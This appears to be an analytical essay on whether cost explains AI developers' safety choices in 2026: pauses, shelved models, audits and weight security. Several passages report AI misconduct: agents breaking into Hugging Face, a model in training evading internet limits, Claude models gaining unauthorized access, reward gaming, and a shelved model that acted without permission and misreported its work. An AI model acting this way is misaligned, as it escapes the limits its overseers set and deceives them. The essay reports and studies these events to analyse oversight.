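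But a watermark can benefit other people much more than it benefits OpenAI. The four-to-one majority in the first survey presumably expected some benefit from detection. Most of it would go to teachers, readers and regulators, who don't pay OpenAI for it. Nobody is likely to sue the company over a student's essay, so its own saving *a* is close to zero.

The benefits also depend on how many developers take part. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who works on text watermarks, told Axios that regulators have no way to know what share of the content on Facebook or X comes from AI. He said this would be much easier to work out if the five largest providers all marked their output. Text from casual users who don't remove the marks would be enough for a rough estimate, so it matters less here than in a classroom that the marks are easy to remove. A single developer that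 adopted the watermark in 2023 would have provided little of this benefit and risked losing customers. OpenAI could therefore have been right that a watermark on ChatGPT alone would achieve little, even if a watermark on every major chatbot would be worthwhile.

Adoption under the AI Act does not show whether companies had held back because they feared losing customers or because they saw little benefit, since a large enough penalty would make them adopt watermarks either way. OpenAI's API may provide better evidence, because businesses outside Europe can turn textGrain on for some models and no law obliges most of them to. If few of them do, a lack of demand would explain much of the delay. If many do, OpenAI's worry about its customers was probably too broad.

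## Pauses, delayed releases and restricted capabilities

OpenAI went without watermarking for years, although it costs almost nothing to run. Pausing training, delaying releases and withholding capabilities are much more expensive, yet by October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their training and kept their strongest cybersecurity capabilities from the general public, and OpenAI had shelved a model shortly before its planned release. If the size of the alignment tax decided adoption, developers would be expected to avoid these measures unless a law required them. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a pledge to pause does fit that explanation.

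### What a two-week delay costs

Suppose a company's sales are running at $40 billion a year, and a new model would raise them by 5%, or $2 billion a year. Delaying the release by two weeks would lose about $77 million in revenue. The company would still collect its usual $1.5 billion over those two weeks, because customers keep paying for the models already on sale. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, because the company also avoids the cost of running the new model. If that cost were half of the extra revenue, the delay would reduce profit by about $38 million.

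The loss can be much larger if a rival releases a better model during those two weeks. If customers who account for 1% of the company's sales switch to it for a year, the company loses another $400 million, five times as much as the delay itself cost.

A pause in training may cost more than a late release because it can push back every later model too. Suppose the company's sales double each year, entirely because of new models. If it stays two weeks behind its original schedule, its sales will be about 2.6% lower than they would have been, or roughly $1 billion a year at the $40 billion rate. The real loss is probably smaller, because staff can use a pause to prepare the next training run and some growth doesn't depend on new models. But managers who have to decide quickly can't know whether a two-week delay will cost $38 million or $1 billion.

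### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic pledged to pause if a model reached a level before those safeguards were ready. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained this pledge.

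Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had found it hard to tell when a model reached a level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that better models appeared before the results came in. Governments had acted slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also thought one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged the highest of its own security levels for AI models "currently not possible".

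The main reason was competition. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

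This reasoning matches the two-developer game, in which a developer that adopts safety measures alone loses sales to its rival. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge because of a disadvantage it expected. It's also uncertain whether a lone pause would make the world less safe. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe fell when one company slowed down, but the model can't settle the question because it leaves out the safety research that a company might have to give up, which was Anthropic's main concern. Anthropic's argument may be sincere, but it also favors the choice that earns more money.

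The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its safeguards. The original policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version allowed it whenever a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the new policy's lead author, disagreed about whether the company had ever promised to pause alone. One quoted an earlier text that promised delays "if needed" and thought it would be odd to read this as excusing Anthropic from delays whenever its rivals carried on.

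The change is therefore mostly in where Anthropic starts. It used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if its rivals had weaker ones. It now starts with looser safeguards and promises to tighten them if its rivals tighten theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025, including the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and described their cost to the company as reasonable. In the same rewrite of its policy, it gave up the commitment that might have been ruinous. This is some of the strongest evidence for the claim, because the company's values, its customers and the political climate were the same for both decisions. It doesn't isolate cost completely, because if RAND is right, no company could reach the highest level of security alone, however much it spent.

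The new promises also depend on competition, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
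| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first two situations, a delay would move few sales to rivals, because they are either far behind or also holding back. In the game's terms, Anthropic has promised to delay only when *g* is small. In other cases, Anthropic says in the policy that it would "strongly consider pausing", but it doesn't commit to doing so.

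A pledge to pause can also make a company less willing to admit that a model is dangerous. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this as a reason for the change, saying it had an incentive not to declare a higher level because that would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. If so, these requirements can weaken the testing that is supposed to trigger them.

### Looser commitments at other times

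OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. In the quarterly version of the two-developer game, a rule like this kept both developers careful. It is riskier with more than two companies, because one careless developer can give all the others a reason to relax.

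The *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI attributed the change partly to automated tests, which could save time without making the testing worse. Still, if the claim is right, testing should get shorter when a rival's model is nearly ready.

Anthropic has also made its own safety policy easier to follow, though the changes may have been sensible. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it introduced its stronger safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model. Anthropic argued that only a few employees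 could steal a model, and that the dangers it was guarding against came mainly from the much larger number of outside users.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the evidence against the claim comes from a few months in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these pauses:

| What paused | What prompted it | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that the Astra model had critical cyber abilities | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research, work on products |
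| Anthropic, summer: outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Several weeks, but some environments were still paused on 31 August | Other reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, September: training, testing and internal tool use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Apparently customers' use of released models |

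According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, during a test of how well they could turn software flaws into working attacks, and also hacked four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart.

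OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The company did estimate that monitoring, a continuing cost, now takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it covers, though this varies between tasks. If a company spent $1 billion a year on running models in its training and tests, monitoring would add $200 million, more than twice the cost of the two-week delay in the earlier example. Customers are unlikely to notice, because this monitoring doesn't slow down the answers they pay for.

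The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when a model in training bypassed its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had written that its teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. Staff either treated this alert as less urgent or responded more slowly than planned. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* suggests that the chatbot incident was not the only reason for concern.

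OpenAI used the 11-day pause to test its defenses by telling teams of agents to escape from their isolated environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after it had repaired the weaknesses. Two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other flaws earlier in the year, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI had told the two organizations it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

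OpenAI has ended the pause but now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, having them practice browsing on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. If models trained this way are worse at using real websites, OpenAI will have accepted a performance tax as well as a delay.

### Anthropic's earlier precautions

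Anthropic's summer pauses followed incidents involving its own models. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left an internet connection open. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company restarted its own cybersecurity tests once it had a classifier that could block escape attempts in real time. The company also required outside testers to adopt new precautions before it resumed their tests.

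Anthropic's precautions before these incidents are harder to explain as a response to embarrassment. In February it threw away three days of training on a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model had begun to game its rewards. For example, the model wrote notes to an imaginary reviewer and added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. These are the automatically scored tasks a model practices on during reinforcement learning. Staff found problems in more than 10% of them and fixed those before putting them back into use.

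That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If each engineer cost the company $1 million a year, three months of work by all 150 would have cost about $38 million, plus any revenue lost from the missing features.

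These measures were voluntary and probably expensive, but they also protected the product. A training environment that rewards cheating teaches a coding assistant to fake its results, and customers would notice. Security work guards against theft of Anthropic's models as well as harm the models could do to the public. To test what would happen without this quality control, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automatic grader. None of the released models that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. The freeze may therefore have been worth its cost to Anthropic, even without counting the benefit to others.

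### Models and abilities held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company gave no new release date.

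Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but persistence and unauthorized action can be hard to separate. An agent that keeps trying may be more useful to a programmer, but also more likely to get around a restriction. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work either, so part of the reason to withhold the model was commercial.

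OpenAI had also delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in the summer. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework. It voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September, further tests had confirmed that Astra was at the critical level. In one, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards were by then good enough to release the model.

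OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. Anthropic had gone further in April, deciding not to release its Mythos model to the public because of similar cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. It later gave selected organizations access to Mythos without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, while ordinary customers got a model called Fable that had them.

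Restricting one ability usually costs much less than delaying the whole model. Suppose the new model would earn an extra $2 billion a year, a tenth of it from advanced cybersecurity. Withholding the cybersecurity ability for two weeks would cost less than $8 million, compared with $77 million for delaying the whole model. The cost is lower still if the developer sells the ability to approved customers, who are probably among those willing to pay the most for it.

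A restriction at launch is also easier on customers than a withdrawal, because a business loses more once it has built the model into its work. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its latest models, having opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier that month. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that the suspension annoyed cybersecurity and technology companies.

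### Why the companies held back

Accidents explain much of the timing because they raised *a*, the amount a developer expects to save by being careful. If another break-in like the one at Hugging Face cost OpenAI $2 billion in lawsuits, lost contracts and repairs, a $77 million pause would pay for itself by lowering the chance of such an accident by four percentage points. OpenAI had good reason to think a repeat was likely. In tests modeled on the incident, its GPT-5.6 Sol model, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

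Both companies also expected to sell shares to the public, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A second accident just before a sale could have been especially expensive, although investors don't like delays either. But accidents can't explain Anthropic's measures in February and April, which came before the incidents it disclosed. They also don't fully explain why OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI delayed it partly because of test results, under a safety framework it had written itself.

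Fear of regulation probably mattered too, though it's hard to say how much. Members of Congress were calling for action after the security incidents, and an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office discusses a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. A company that pauses voluntarily may hope to avoid a stricter rule, so its pause is only weak evidence of what it would do without the threat of regulation.

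It also helped that both companies had other products to sell. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol while it held back Astra, and GPT-6 Astra while it held back GPT-6.1. Work on customer products continued during the August pause. A company that had to delay its only model would have lost all of its sales, not just the extra revenue from an improvement, so a start-up may find a two-week pause far more painful than OpenAI did.

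A slowdown by rivals doesn't explain OpenAI's August pause. When OpenAI announced it on 18 August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, and it didn't disclose its halted tests and training environments until 31 August. Unless the companies had spoken privately, OpenAI stopped training without knowing that its closest competitor had stopped some of its own. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the two-developer game, in which a developer never adopts a measure when *g* is large.

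The most likely reason is that *g* was small because the pauses were short. In the example, $77 million is about 0.2% of a year's sales. OpenAI may have lost far more than that, but it could clearly survive a two-week pause. Customers seldom change suppliers over a two-week delay, and many would not have known that a better model was almost ready. By the same method, a six-month delay would cost $1 billion in sales of the new model, and rivals would have time to release several models and win customers permanently. The pledge that Anthropic dropped had no time limit. Developers have so far accepted the losses from pauses lasting days or weeks, and there is little evidence on whether any would do so for a pause lasting months.

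### Requests to slow down together

Anthropic distinguished two kinds of "pacing" in its August post. Inside a company, pacing means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means an arrangement that stops companies from competing by being careless. Anthropic had done some of the first and asked for the second as soon as possible, through a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. It also mentioned a recent letter calling for more coordination, which some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed.

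On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies coordinate the speed of their progress and that governments cooperate globally. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

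These requests fit the two-developer game, in which both developers can gain from a rule that binds them both. They are also easy to make, because signing a letter doesn't delay a model and a company that expects no agreement can safely support one. But Anthropic's request is at least consistent with its February policy, in which it promised to hold back if its rivals took strong precautions.

An agreement would face two practical difficulties. Competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products, which is presumably why Anthropic asked for a lawful mechanism. Companies would also need a way to check on one another. Anthropic stopped some of its training for weeks before outsiders learned of it, and a company could restart just as quietly. OpenAI's training was running again on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October. Such secrecy made pacing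 harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

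## Outside audits, safety testing and security

Outside auditors could do some of the checking that an agreement to slow down would need. Audits are also a safety measure in their own right, as are developers' tests of their own models and the protection of model weights from theft. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. An audit costs far less than a pause, but AI companies gave outsiders only limited access until autumn 2026. Since then they have negotiated hard over what auditors may see and publish.

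### What the work costs

A developer that tests its own models pays for staff and computing. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the cost of running benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold each year. At those rates, a set of tests that costs $1 million today would cost between $9 million and $324 million in two years. The company in the earlier example, with sales of $40 billion a year, could afford even $324 million, about 0.8% of its sales. But the range is too wide to plan a budget around, and safety tests may not follow the same trend as other benchmarks.

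Audits have so far needed very few people. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. Anthropic supplied free tokens but paid no fee. It did not pay the salaries either, since METR is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In October, six METR staff began working at Anthropic with much wider access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

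Anthropic has a more expensive arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. These are planned investments, and Accenture may use some of the capacity to serve other customers.

Security against the most capable attackers would cost far more. IFP, a policy research group, judged that full-scale data centers able to resist them would need "tens of billions in funding". It gave no breakdown and proposed that the US government own the buildings.

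The table compares these figures with the sales of the $40 billion company. It assumes, as before, that each person costs $1 million a year, no matter who pays.

| Measure | Published figure | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of Anthropic's research | 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | about 0.001% |
| METR's team at Anthropic, for a year | 6 staff | 0.015% |
| Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture | $1 billion over five years | 0.5% |
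| Data centers with the strongest security | tens of billions of dollars | 75%, if the total is $30 billion |

Six evaluators would cost $6 million a year, while the two-week delay in the earlier example cost almost thirteen times as much, $77 million in lost sales. If price decided adoption, audits should have become routine long before anyone paused training. But METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had only run informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access, but it had no formal arrangement with any of them.

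### Delay, secrets and lawsuits

Delay is probably not the main deterrent. Outsiders used to test the final version of a model shortly before its release, when a problem is most expensive to fix. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests also come too late to be useful. The behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and a model may do the most damage while only its developer is using it.

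Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants embedded evaluators instead. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can study a model while the company is still training it, so their work need not delay release. Reuters reported that AI companies were promoting outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down, which would make them a less disruptive alternative to the pauses of that summer. A serious finding could still cause a long delay, but only if the company acted on it.

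Companies have worried more about their secrets. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators would take information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports.

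Suppose there is a 2% chance that an evaluator leaks a training method worth $2 billion to the company. The expected loss is $40 million, almost seven times the yearly cost of the six evaluators. These figures are invented, but they show how a company could find an audit expensive even if someone else paid the auditor in full.

Precautions against leaks can make evaluators less useful. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organizations, METR could no longer work with both Anthropic and OpenAI at once. There are few experienced evaluators, so exclusive contracts would leave some developers without one.

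The information a company most wants to hide may also be the best evidence of danger. A precise figure for how much a new method speeds up research would help rivals copy it, but it would also help the public judge how quickly the risks are growing. METR faced this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason concerns safety and may be right, but outsiders can't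 tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for commercial reasons.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI fired three people that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn much less when employees won't talk to them.

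A plaintiff could use an auditor's report in court, just like the company's own test records. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A detailed outside report on a company's incidents would save a plaintiff a great deal of work. But the state also accuses OpenAI of putting growth before safety, and a company that had let auditors in and followed their advice could deny that more easily.

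### Whether the companies kept their promises

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 29 September, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which, as quoted by CNBC, calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

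Both companies had agreements with evaluators by mid-November, on quite different terms:

| Evaluator | Developer | Scale | What the evaluator can't see or publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | 6 staff | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anything Anthropic does not approve |
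| Apollo Research | OpenAI | 6 staff for 4 months | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | Results about unreleased models, and confidential information |

Anthropic has kept its promise for one evaluator, METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access, and Reuters reported that this access was roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish. Accenture's work was at an early stage, although Anthropic had named the firm its first embedded evaluator.

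OpenAI has kept less of its promise. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first evaluators. But Transluce, a nonprofit, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

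OpenAI's announcement linked the program to the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the program plausibly satisfied the accord, but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger pledge and appeared to be retreating from it. The accord set a very low standard, under which a company can "partner" with an evaluator for six weeks, on a few models of its own choosing. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to start the program. He was less sure about Goodfire, because its study of the internals of OpenAI's models is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and looked to him like contract work.

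Both companies faced similarly low costs, so cost doesn't explain why Anthropic gave METR more access than OpenAI gave anyone. Customers are also unlikely to change suppliers because of an audit. The companies may have differed in how much they valued their secrets or a reputation for keeping their word.

### Cheap audits and weak audits

Audits may have spread only because companies chose weak ones. Suppose a thorough audit would cost a developer $60 million, including the risks of leaks and lawsuits, and a superficial one $2 million. After either, the developer can truthfully announce that outsiders have audited it. If the public can't tell the two apart, both earn the same goodwill, worth perhaps $10 million. The developer would then gain $8 million from the superficial audit and lose $50 million on the thorough one.

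Some evidence against this is that outside reviewers have published findings the companies can't have wanted. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was weak evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. A survey is one of the cheapest tests a developer can run, and Anthropic might have kept relying on this one if nobody outside the company had criticized it.

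METR's November report was also awkward. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. At the time, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

But Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR therefore did not verify the company's statement that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in one sample week.

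How evaluators are funded can also weaken them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic was paying its evaluator, Accenture, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and describes an open letter from evaluators against this kind of overlap. Accenture may do honest work, but it could lose the joint business as well as the audit contract by publishing a harsh report.

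Refusing payment removes only some of an evaluator's conflicts of interest, because the evaluator still needs the company to give it access. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Small teams will also miss things. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Suppose Anthropic's staff produce 5,000 relevant documents a week and each evaluator can read 100. Six evaluators then read 12% of them. If ten documents that week reveal the same problem, and the evaluators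 choose what to read at random, the chance that they see at least one is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72%

If only one document reveals it, the chance is 12%. Evaluators don't read at random, so they should do better, but a small team is still much more likely to notice a widespread bad habit than a rare, serious mistake.

Evaluators have tried to make weak audits easier to recognize. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody acts on what they find. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its agreement with OpenAI, which gives it the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and document its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If readers used this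 information, a superficial audit would earn less than $10 million of goodwill, and a thorough one might earn more.

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an audit every year from 2028, but requiring audits doesn't make them good. Unless the rules also specify what auditors may see and publish, a developer that doesn't want an audit will buy the cheapest one that counts. Anthropic said in September that no such standards existed and that there was no settled way to fund the work. A developer that hires evaluators now may partly be preparing for the law, and may hope that its own arrangements become the standard. Anthropic's arrangement with METR's team would be a much stricter standard than Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI.

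### Protecting model weights

Developers have a commercial reason to protect their weights, because a thief could sell access to a model that cost the developer a lot to train. A 2024 RAND report defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 stops amateurs, and Level 2 also stops professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. At Level 5, a company could withstand a determined attack by one of the most capable states.

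Most companies seem to be well below Level 5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most of them at Level 2 or 3 and suggests that reaching Level 5 could take five years of research. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and weights, gave a similar estimate and said some of the most advanced companies may be starting on parts of Level 4. Companies don't publish their level, so these are informed guesses. Public commitments were modest too. When IFP published its essay, Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

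IFP attributes the underinvestment to competition and to harm that falls on people other than the developer. For instance, if a foreign state secretly altered a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits would not fall.

An invented example shows where a company would stop adding security. Suppose that moving from Level 2 to Level 3 costs $300 million a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of a theft that would cost the company $20 billion. The company makes the move because it saves $400 million a year on average. Now suppose that Level 5 costs another $3 billion a year, the same as a $30 billion data center spread over ten years. It removes a further 2% yearly chance of theft, this time by a hostile state, which would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. Level 5 would save $4.4 billion a year on average, more than it costs, but only $400 million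 of that would go to the company, so the company would lose money by adopting it.

RAND studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the governments and industry bodies behind them believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. They used both penalties and incentives to make safeguards worthwhile for companies. IFP would start by lowering the cost of security. It wants the US government to develop the tools for Level 5 now, without requiring anyone to use them, so that the country could raise security quickly if AI became important enough to its defense. That would shorten the five-year wait, which no company could avoid by spending more at the last minute.

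Strong security also conflicts with thorough audits. An embedded evaluator who can examine unreleased models and source code is one more insider who could steal them or be bribed by a spy. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security risks and gives them devices to use on its premises. At Level 5, a company would have to give far fewer people access to its weights, so each outside evaluator would be harder to justify.

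## Influences on adoption other than cost

Embedded evaluators would have cost Anthropic and OpenAI about the same, yet Anthropic gave METR far more access than OpenAI gave anyone. Differences like this are relevant to the claim's fourth premise, that cost itself explains which safety measures developers adopt. Customers, courts, employees, executives and expected laws also affect developers' choices.

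### Two meanings of cost

Whether the premise is true depends on what counts as a cost. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

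If the alignment tax is defined as all of a measure's disadvantages to the developer minus all its advantages, no evidence could refute the claim that the tax determines adoption. Anthropic's refusal could be explained by saying that it valued its reputation, its employees' loyalty or its principles more than the contract, so the tax was negative. If Anthropic had given in, the explanation could be that the tax was too high. The claim would mean only that companies do what they think is best for them.

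A definition this broad can still be useful in a theoretical model. Tsoy gives each firm a single cost that combines its ordinary expenses with its losses from accidents, including reputational damage and regulatory penalties. The model can make predictions because Tsoy specifies how these losses vary before working out what the firms will do. Outsiders usually have to infer from a real company's choice how much it values its reputation, so they can't use that value to explain the choice.

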